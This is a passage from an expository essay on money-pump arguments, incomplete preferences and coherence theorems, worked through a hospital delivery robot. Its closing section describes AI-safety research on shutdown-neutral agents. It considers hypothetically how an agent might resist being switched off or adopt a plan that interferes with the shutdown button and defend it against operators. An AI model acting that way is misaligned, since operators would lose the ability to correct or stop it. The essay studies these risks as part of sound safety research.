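In Gustafsson's version, the agent already holds the equivalent of the four-step corridor and would keep it by refusing every offer. He needs this detail because he doesn't think missing a better option is always irrational. Suppose a trader makes an endless series of offers, each adding to the agent's money, but takes everything back and charges a fee if the agent accepts them all. Wherever the agent stops, it could have had more, even if its preferences are faultless. A building has only finitely many junctions, so a hospital could reasonably object to the extra corridor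 step without settling whether missing a better option is irrational in endless cases like this.

### The case for the premises

Gustafsson defends the premise that only open options matter by comparing a missed route to a sunk cost. At junction 2, the robot can no longer take C. It might have planned at the pharmacy never to take D, but its reason was that C was better, which no longer bears on the choice between B and D.

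The robot could instead treat "D after passing up C" as worse than D alone. Gustafsson answers that it is irrational to care about a missed opportunity for its own sake. He acknowledges that this restricts what an agent may rationally want, which a purely formal theory of choice would not do.

He also has to explain why an irrational sequence must contain an irrational choice. His reason is that agents act at one moment at a time, so if both choices were acceptable, a ban on the sequence would not determine which one the robot should avoid. He thinks the earlier choice is the mistake, because the robot then turned down something better than what it ended up with.

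Another premise is that if two options remain incomparable when one is made worse, they also remain incomparable under some worsening of the other. The hospital's rulebook meets this condition because B remains incomparable with C if either the corridor or the sterile zone gets longer.

Finally, Gustafsson holds that rationality can't depend on luck, so if some possible building would force the robot into a loss, its preferences are irrational even if nobody ever builds it. This makes sense for a theory of rationality, but an engineer would also want to know how common such buildings are.

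In the comments on *There are no coherence theorems*, one critic rejects precaution because the robot can make a good choice later. Suppose the robot would take the sterile zone at junction 4 of the second building only once in a hundred times. Going on from junction 3 then means an average of 0.02 sterile steps and 3.96 corridor steps, compared with 1 sterile step and no corridor steps for leaving there. These averages are incomparable, so the small risk of two sterile steps doesn't make going on worse. The critic suspects that precaution seems plausible because people treat incomparable options as tied, and a small risk would break a tie.

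Gustafsson discusses a similar objection, in which the agent is certain that it will choose well later. He replies that his argument assumes nothing about the agent's predictions. Such certainty would undermine the argument, he says, only if it were irrational for the agent to depart from its expected choice, which would contradict the premise that only open options matter. The argument's strength therefore depends largely on that premise.

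### Incomplete, indeterminate or not yet compared

The hospital could have complete preferences without having considered every pair of routes. On Gustafsson's account, a preference is a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one compares them. Similarly, a calculator has a method for finding any sum without storing the sum of every pair of numbers. The hospital's preferences have a gap only if there are two routes for which, if it compared them, it would find neither at least as good as the other.

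Preferences can also be indeterminate, meaning that an agent is undecided among several complete rankings. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz uses this idea to model gaps. Gustafsson discusses his example, which has the same structure as the hospital's map. The night nurses rank the options B, C, D from best to worst, and the infection-control team ranks them C, D, B. If the robot follows the nurses' ranking at junction 1, it continues on, heading for B. If it then follows the infection-control team's ranking at junction 2, it takes D, although both groups prefer C to D.

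Rabinowicz concludes that a sequence can be irrational even if each choice in it is acceptable. Gustafsson replies that continuing looks acceptable only if the agent ignores what it might do next. Rabinowicz suggests changing the example so that the agent is wrongly confident that it will take B. Gustafsson answers that the ban on the sequence would still not guide the agent at any particular moment.

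A commenter on Thornley's essay proposes treating all gaps as indeterminacy and applying each ranking to the whole tree. The nurses' ranking then leads to B and the infection-control team's to C. The robot reaches D only if it changes rankings on the way.

### Transitivity without completeness

Gustafsson assumes completeness in his argument for transitivity. His money pump against cyclic preferences doesn't need this assumption, but preferences can be free of cycles without being transitive. For example, an agent could prefer X to Y and Y to Z but find X and Z incomparable. Gustafsson uses completeness to rule out such cases.

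One commenter tried to construct a money pump for this case. The agent chooses between X and Z and happens to take Z. It then pays a penny to change to Y and another to change to X, so it ends up with X but two pence poorer than if it had taken X at the start. Thornley replied that an agent that knew the offers were coming would take X at the start.

The commenter pointed out that such an agent would even pay a penny for X at the start, to avoid paying two later. If nobody were going to make the later offers, it might take Z instead. The agent is therefore paying to have fewer options. Thornley was "inclined to call it irrational", but noted that the agent never ends up with something worse than it could have had. He also said he had become less sure that advanced artificial agents would know all their trades in advance. If they don't, the original pump works.

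Rulebooks avoid this problem, because Censi and colleagues proved that their rankings are transitive.

### The dispute over coherence theorems

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem links four axioms to expected utility. It doesn't involve losses, and it is true whether or not anyone ought to satisfy the axioms. Gustafsson's reasoning may be just as rigorous, but he concludes that rational agents must satisfy them. A reader who rejects one of his premises about rational choice can reject that conclusion without finding an error in the reasoning.

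Thornley writes that the AI safety community had discussed "coherence theorems" for about fifteen years. These theorems supposedly show that an agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that is worse than another available one. He argues that none of the cited theorems states this. The complete class theorem comes close because it concerns strategies that do worse than others, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete.

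He adds that, for artificial agents, the argument needs the premise that advanced systems will actually consider only the options still open, not just that it is rational to do so. He finds this premise easy to doubt, because a system could also consider the options it has already turned down.

Several critics objected to the title. One compared it to saying there are no impossibility theorems about voting because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem don't always hold. Thornley replied that people could use the term "coherence theorem" however they liked, but that the theorem he described did not exist. The same critic said that almost nobody believed every advanced AI must maximise expected utility, since a system could depart from it in some trivial matter that never came up. Thornley answered that he was denying the weaker claim that every such departure creates at least one possible situation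 in which the agent chooses a worse strategy.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher whose writing the essay criticises, offered to supply the missing theorem. His first step was that an agent with cyclic preferences will keep paying pennies to go round the cycle. His second was that an agent that can't compare two goods has no preference against swapping them, so he could swap them in whichever direction helped to complete a money pump. He argued that these steps, together with the complete class theorem, produce a coherence theorem. Thornley replied that the first step rules out cycles but doesn't establish transitivity, and that the second fails against an agent that won't accept anything worse than what it has already turned down.

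Yudkowsky then compared Thornley's case to pointing at a rock, which can't lose anything it wants because it wants nothing. Thornley answered that a rock can be represented as indifferent between all options, and therefore as having complete preferences. Yudkowsky also asked for a concrete example of what an agent with incomplete preferences would do. Thornley described the structure of such preferences but gave no sequence of actions.

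The hospital's map can provide an example. Suppose the robot remembers whether the side door was open. If it was, the robot delivers by B on some days and C on others, but never by D. If the door was locked, the robot delivers by B on some days and D on others. As before, no utility function that rates C above D fits these choices, yet the robot never takes a route when a strictly better one was available.

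Other critics argued that decision theory treats agents as black boxes, so memory and preference are not separate. On this view, the robot might be maximising a utility function over whole histories, including which doors were open. Thornley replied that we can then no longer use the argument to predict behaviour. An agent that pays to exchange vanilla for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla is losing money if it cares about flavours, but it may want exactly that sequence of trades.

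One commenter suggested a weaker theorem that might hold without completeness. An agent with transitive but incomplete preferences would act as if it picked a utility function at random at the start and then followed it throughout. Thornley thought someone had already proved roughly this result. On the hospital's map, the robot at the pharmacy would pick either the nurses' ranking or the infection-control team's, and deliver by B or C accordingly.

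## Choice rules that keep incomparability and avoid loss

The robot can avoid the long corridor route (D) by picking a complete ranking at the pharmacy and following it. It can also avoid D while leaving the sterile route (B) unranked against the two corridor routes, if it uses a suitable rule to choose at junctions.

### Keeping the current plan unless something is better

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes an agent that swaps what it has only for something it strictly prefers. It won't swap an anchovy pizza for a mushroom pizza, or a mushroom pizza for an anchovy one.

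If the robot leaves the pharmacy planning to take the short corridor route (C), it takes the side door rather than going on past junction 1, because going on would swap C for B, which isn't better. If it starts with B, it doesn't switch to C at junction 1 or to D at junction 2. If it starts with D, it switches to C at junction 1. The robot therefore never takes D, whichever plan it starts with.

A committee behaves the same way if each member can veto any change. The night nurses would veto a move from B to C, and the infection-control team would veto a move from C to B. One can still number the routes so that every swap the robot accepts raises the number, for example 3 for C, 2 for B and 1 for D. *Why Subagents?* calls such a numbering a weak utility function. A higher number doesn't mean the robot will accept the swap, and B's number could also be above C's or below D's.

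The rule fails in a building whose map mirrors the hospital's, where the long corridor starts at junction 1 and junction 2 leads to the sterile zone or the short corridor. The robot's current plan is D. Staff first offer B, and they offer C only if the robot accepts B. The robot refuses B because it isn't better than D, so it spends six steps in the corridor when it could have spent four. Decision theorists call this a sweetening case because the later offer is an improved version of what the agent started with.

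A robot that looked at the whole map would change from D to C immediately. The loss comes from judging each swap by itself.

### Remembering what was turned down

Thornley's rule for avoiding the money pump is that the robot will not choose anything strictly worse than an option it has already turned down. On the hospital's map, a robot that passes the side door has turned down C, so at junction 2 it takes B.

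Thornley proves that this rule never makes the robot act against its own preferences, provided that strict preferences are transitive and the robot knows the map and can predict its own later choices. Suppose the robot passed up X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X, which leaves Z. If Z were worse than Y, it would also be worse than X by transitivity. Both options would then be worse than X, and the robot would have foreseen this and taken X.

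An agent with cyclic preferences can avoid loss only by acting against one of them. The hospital that prefers Q to P, R to Q and P to R can avoid paying the supplier by sticking to a plan, but at some point it must refuse a route that it strictly prefers. The rule for B and D doesn't require this, because it only settles a choice that the preferences leave open.

The wording matters in the mirror building because a robot that takes D at junction 1 never had a direct offer of C, so one could argue that it never turned C down. Thornley later gave a fuller version, the Caprice Rule, which also covers future options. Under this rule, the agent rules out a sequence of choices if another available sequence leads to something at least as good on each of the agent's utilities and better on at least one. It then chooses arbitrarily among the remaining sequences. In the mirror building, this rules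 out D and leaves B and C.

### Choosing a plan for the whole tree

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) turns this idea into a formal choice rule and proves that the rule prevents such losses. It builds on Strong Maximality, a rule for single choices from *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley, 2015). An agent following Strong Maximality first eliminates every option that is strictly worse than another. It then eliminates any option tied with an eliminated one, and repeats this step until no more options drop out.

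The second step matters when preferences aren't transitive. In Bradley's example, a teacher ranks Ann above Bob and puts Bob level with Carol, but can't rank Ann against Carol. If all three are candidates, Bob is eliminated because Ann ranks above him, and the second step then eliminates Carol because she is level with Bob. If only Ann and Carol are candidates, the teacher may choose either. Bradley proves that with finitely many options, the rule always leaves something to choose exactly when the preferences are Suzumura consistent, meaning that no cycle of "at least as good as" contains a strict preference. For transitive preferences, such as those of a rulebook, the second step eliminates nothing, so the rule selects the nondominated options.

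Petersen's version for sequences of choices is called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each junction, the robot may follow a plan if:

- (a) the plan is strongly maximal among the plans still open, and
- (b) the plan was not strictly worse than another acceptable plan at an earlier point.

At junction 2, B and D both pass condition (a), but D fails condition (b) because C was better when the side door was available.

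For transitive preferences and a finite map without chance, three steps show why the robot can't lose:

1. Strict preference has no cycles, so the map contains at least one outcome with nothing better than it. The robot starts on a plan that leads to such an outcome, x.
2. At each later junction on the way, x is still open, and so is nothing that was closed at the start. Nothing open is therefore better than x, and the robot can always carry on.
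3. If the robot switches to a different plan, condition (b) prevents it from switching to anything worse than an outcome it could have had at the start.

Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it can neither be forced into a sure loss nor stumble into one. The four-junction building from Gustafsson's Precaution Money Pump is a good test of this. Under Precaution, the robot left at junction 1 and spent five steps in the corridor. Under Dynamic Strong Maximality, the nondominated outcomes are one sterile step and four corridor steps. The robot passes the first two junctions, then either leaves through the sterile zone at junction 3 or takes the four-step corridor at junction 4. It never takes the two-step sterile route at junction 4, because it has already passed up the one-step sterile route at junction 3.

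Gustafsson would object to condition (b) because it refers to options that are no longer open. The proof doesn't answer that objection, which is about rationality, but it shows that a designer can build a robot that leaves rules unranked and avoids the loss.

Petersen considers several ways the robot could look ahead, and the choice matters. A naive agent picks its favourite plan and reconsiders at every junction. It is safe from loss when there are no chance events, and also when there are, provided their probabilities don't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. That condition would fail if visitors decided whether to open a door by guessing which way the robot would turn after it. A resolute agent sticks to its first plan, so it can't drift into a worse one.

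A sophisticated agent works backwards from the end, but has to decide what to predict it will do when two later options are incomparable. One procedure splits the problem into a case for each option. If the robot would take B at junction 2, it may choose B or C at the start, and if it would take D, it should choose C. Comparing the answers leaves B and C. This works on the hospital's map, but Petersen proves that splitting combined with ordinary Strong Maximality can fail for some Suzumura-consistent agents. Splitting combined with his dynamic version of Strong Maximality doesn't fail, even when probabilities depend on later plans.

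These results assume finite decision trees, preferences that stay the same over time and precise probabilities. Petersen's article *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*, is on this subject.

### When later offers depend on chance

Under uncertainty, the robot compares plans by their average results, so avoiding a worse plan doesn't guarantee the best result on every run. Suppose a robot in the mirror building that accepts B has only a 50 per cent chance of being able to change to C. If it accepts B and changes whenever it can, it averages 0.5 sterile steps and 2 corridor steps. If it keeps D, it takes 6 corridor steps and no sterile steps. Neither plan is better on both rules, so the robot may keep D, even though C would have become available on half of its runs.

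One critic of Thornley's reply finds this unsatisfactory. Accepting B never leads to anything worse than D, and sometimes leads to something better. Surely the robot should accept? Thornley answers that a general principle of this kind produces cycles. The hospital's routes show how, if three plans choose routes according to which of three porters is on duty:

| Plan | Porter 1 | Porter 2 | Porter 3 |
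|---|---|---|---|
| X | C | B | D |
| Y | D | C | B |
| Z | B | D | C |

X is better than Y when porter 1 is on duty and incomparable with it otherwise. The same holds for Y over Z with porter 2, and for Z over X with porter 3. An agent that followed the critic's principle would therefore prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. If the porters are equally likely to be on duty, all three plans also give the same odds of B, C and D.

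Thornley accepts a weaker principle, under which an agent prefers one plan to another if the first does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. A plan does not count as doing at least as well in a case where the two outcomes are incomparable.

A related dispute concerns plans whose odds can be compared even though their outcomes can't be compared in any case. Suppose the robot faces two unmarked doors. One leads to a corridor and the other to a sterile zone, and both arrangements are equally likely. The right-hand door means either four corridor steps or one sterile step. The left-hand door means one more step in either place, so five corridor steps or two sterile steps. If the left-hand door leads to the corridor, the robot must compare five corridor steps with one sterile step. If it leads to the sterile zone, the robot must compare two sterile steps with four corridor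 steps. It can't rank the outcomes in either case.

Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, describe two principles that conflict here. Under Stochastic Dominance, the robot must prefer the right-hand door, because it gives the same chances of better outcomes. Under Statewise Maximality, the robot does not have to prefer the right-hand door, because the left-hand door is certain not to lead to a worse outcome. A hospital that compares expected violations also prefers the right-hand door, which averages 0.5 sterile steps and 2 corridor steps, against 1 and 2.5 for the left.

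### What a replanning robot has to remember

A temporal-logic planner that fixes a complete, nondominated policy at the pharmacy needs no record of past choices to avoid D. One that starts afresh at junction 2, with only the current location and the rulebook, may choose D. (A planner with a complete ranking can start afresh without this risk, because it has no gaps.)

If the hospital wants the robot to replan, it can add a record to the planner's state. The record has to hold:

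- the violations that the robot has already committed on this delivery, so that the planner compares whole traces, and
- the violation vectors of the options it has passed up, leaving out any that are worse than another on the list.

On the hospital's map, the record needs only one extra bit, which stores whether the robot passed an open side door. This at most doubles the product automaton, from 22 pairs to 44. A larger map might need a long list, and storing the chosen policy could take less space. The record would also stop Kulkarni and Fu's opportunistic planner from slipping from a guarantee of C to one of D by way of B.

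The planner should use the record to break ties among the options that are nondominated now. A strict ban on anything worse than C could leave the robot with no permitted move. This would happen if staff closed the sterile zone after the robot had passed junction 1, because only D would be left. If the robot learns that a spill had blocked the short corridor all along, it should also delete C from the record, because C was never available.

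The hospital must decide when to erase the record as well. If it judges each delivery separately, it can do so when the robot reaches the ward. But suppose it cares about total violations over two days, and it knows that the side door will be locked on Tuesday:

| Monday | Tuesday | Sterile steps | Corridor steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | B | 1 | 4 |
| C | D | 0 | 10 |
| B | B | 2 | 0 |
| B | D | 1 | 6 |

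Taking B on Monday is acceptable, and so is taking D on Tuesday, but doing both is worse than taking C on Monday and B on Tuesday. The robot can't use a record to prevent this if it erases the record on Monday night.

### The argument for completing preferences

The strongest case against leaving preferences incomplete rests on losses that build up over many separate choices. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that an agent with incomplete preferences can do better by its own standards if it commits to more complete preferences. Wentworth took the opposite view in an earlier essay and credits Nate Soares with changing his mind.

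In their example, two friends share a pizza. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. They receive a few random offers to change their pizza, and either can veto a change. John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni. They can therefore get stuck with mushroom, although both prefer pepperoni.

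They could sign a contract in which each gives up one of these vetoes. If one kind of offer is more common than the other, the contract could favour one friend, so they let chance decide whether each veto lapses. They set the probabilities so that they get anchovy exactly as often as before. The only change is that they sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom, which suits both.

The same contract works at the hospital. Suppose that on half of all days the robot has orders to take D and gets an offer of B, and on the other half it has orders to take B and gets an offer of C. It has four possible policies:

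| With D, offered B | With B, offered C | Average sterile steps | Average corridor steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Refuse | 0.5 | 3 |
| Accept | Refuse | 1 | 0 |
| Refuse | Accept | 0 | 5 |
| Accept | Accept | 0.5 | 2 |

A robot that switches only to a strictly better policy follows the first policy. The last policy is better because it uses the sterile zone just as often and the corridor less. Here the infection-control team stops vetoing the move from D to B, and in return the nurses stop vetoing the move from B to C.

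Wentworth and Lorell generalise this to any finite set of states in which the agent prefers one state to another and can't rank a third against either, as with C, D and B. They call such preferences strongly incomplete. Their argument uses two probabilities, one for adding a preference that makes the third state more common and one for adding a preference that makes it less common. The third state's frequency changes continuously with both probabilities, so some pair of values leaves that frequency unchanged and shifts probability from the worse state to the better one. Preferences that aren't strongly incomplete can be represented by a utility function, so Wentworth and Lorell conclude that only utility maximisers have no further reason to change.

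They also list weaknesses in the argument. The agent is shortsighted when it considers an offer but farsighted when it signs the contract. If John and David disagree about which offers are likely, they may not find probabilities that suit both. An agent might also accept a worse pizza to trade it later for a better one, in which case the argument has to use each pizza's trading value.

Thornley replied that they had considered only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, the shortsighted veto. In the mirror building, a robot following the Caprice Rule already avoids D, so the contract changes nothing. The contract also changes nothing in the table example if the robot compares complete policies, because the robot then rules out the first policy and may choose any of the other three.

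He then posed a dilemma. If the agent looks ahead, it can avoid the loss without completing its preferences. If it doesn't, it never learns that it has missed anything, so it has no reason to change its preferences. Wentworth answered that an agent may look ahead and still not know which offers will come, and that small decision trees are a poor model of the world. Thornley responded by including the probabilities of later offers in each option, as in the example with a 50 per cent chance of changing to C.

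In the remaining case, a farsighted designer or a training process sets the preferences of a shortsighted agent. Thornley agrees that completing those preferences can help here, but not always. Suppose the agent must choose between two incomparable goods. In half of all cases, choosing the first would lead to an improved version of the second, and in the other half, choosing the second would lead to an improved version of the first. If the agent chooses the first good with probability r, it misses an improvement with probability 0.5(1 − r) + 0.5r = 0.5, so committing it to one good doesn't help. If the two cases have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, committing it to the first good lowers the probability of missing an improvement to 0.4, whereas an agent that looks ahead could avoid the loss altogether.

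Still, the hospital's table partly supports Wentworth and Lorell. Each of the three remaining policies fits a complete ranking that places C above D. The second fits B > C > D, the third fits C > D > B, and the fourth fits C > B > D. The policy the robot rules out fits only D > B > C, which contradicts its preference for C over D. On this schedule, the robot avoids loss only by acting as if its preferences were complete. Unlike an agent with one fixed utility function, it can still follow a different ranking on another schedule.

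### How far past choices narrow later ones

Petersen uses "trammelling" for the worry that repeated choices will gradually remove an agent's freedom to choose either of two incomparable options. On the hospital's map, a robot that has passed the side door always takes B over D, as if it preferred B.

In a part of the essay written with Eric Chen, Petersen argues that this isn't trammelling if the robot knew the map, because it could choose B or C at the pharmacy and is now carrying out that choice. He compares the robot to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, an observer can predict where it will end up, but it could have gone to the other one, and might do so if offered the same choice again.

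Wentworth objected that this only moves the problem to the start. He argued that once the agent picks a plan, it behaves as if it had complete preferences, and for some purposes behaviour is what matters. Petersen replied that the set of acceptable plans hasn't shrunk, so one can't predict from a single run what the agent will choose next time.

The argument doesn't cover options that the robot discovers along the way. Suppose its map shows only the sterile zone beyond junction 2. The robot chooses B over C, arrives at the junction and finds the entrance to the long corridor. It can't rank B against D, but it remembers that C was better than D, so it has to take B. In this case, the earlier choice does settle a later one that the robot never considered.

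Petersen proves limits on this effect for trees without chance. If an unexpected extension of the map brings no new outcomes, the robot keeps all its freedom. If it does bring new ones, the robot can still choose freely among options that are incomparable with each other and that nothing else beats, provided its preferences are transitive. B and C are two such options. He also shows that if outcomes can be sorted into classes so that two outcomes are comparable exactly when they share a class, the robot always keeps a free choice among at least as many outcomes as there are classes. The three delivery routes form two classes, one containing C and D and the other containing only B. This result no longer applies if the hospital includes waiting, because waiting is comparable with both B and C, which aren't comparable with each other.

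A permanent record would narrow choices further. If the robot turned down C last week and never forgets it, it can't take D even on a day when the side door is locked, so it must always take B on such days. Thornley accepts that an agent using his rule this way would move towards complete preferences, though he expects the process might take a very long time or never finish.

### Agents that do not resist being switched off

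Some AI-safety researchers want to build agents with incomplete preferences. They worry that an agent pursuing a goal may resist being switched off, since it can't achieve the goal afterwards. Thornley proposed a remedy in a 2023 contest entry.

If the agent has complete preferences, making it neutral about shutdown requires an exact tie. Suppose it is indifferent between three deliveries before a shutdown tonight and six before a shutdown tomorrow. Adding a delivery to the second option would give it a reason to prevent tonight's shutdown, and adding one to the first would give it a reason to cause it. A gap in its preferences can survive such changes. Thornley's agent prefers more deliveries to fewer when the shutdown time is the same, but has no preference between trajectories with different shutdown times. A further principle for choices under uncertainty is meant to ensure that it won't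 give up deliveries to make one shutdown time more likely than another.

Thornley and colleagues tested part of this idea in 2024 by training simple agents in simulated grid worlds. The more often an agent had chosen a trajectory length, the less reward it received for choosing that length again. The agents learned to vary the length at random while still pursuing their goal effectively within each length. In 2025, Thornley published a proof that preferences of this kind, with some further conditions, lead an agent to maximise expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of different trajectory lengths.

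Wentworth objects that the agent resembles a committee of two, one member concerned with what happens if someone presses the shutdown button and the other with what happens if nobody does. The two might trade, as John and David do, and agree on a plan that interferes with the button. An agent that picks a plan at the start and sticks to it could then defend that plan against its operators. Petersen agrees that having several acceptable plans isn't enough to keep an agent from resisting shutdown, and says that the rest of Thornley's proposal has to prevent this resistance.

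The agent also might not keep its preference gaps. An agent that prefers X to Y has a reason to protect that preference, because losing it could lead to choosing Y. An agent with no preference between two trajectories lacks this reason to protect the gap, because acquiring a preference between them wouldn't lead it to do anything it now considers worse. Thornley regards this as a serious limitation. He mentions training the agent to value keeping its current pattern of preferences as a possible remedy, but says he wouldn't want to rely on it.
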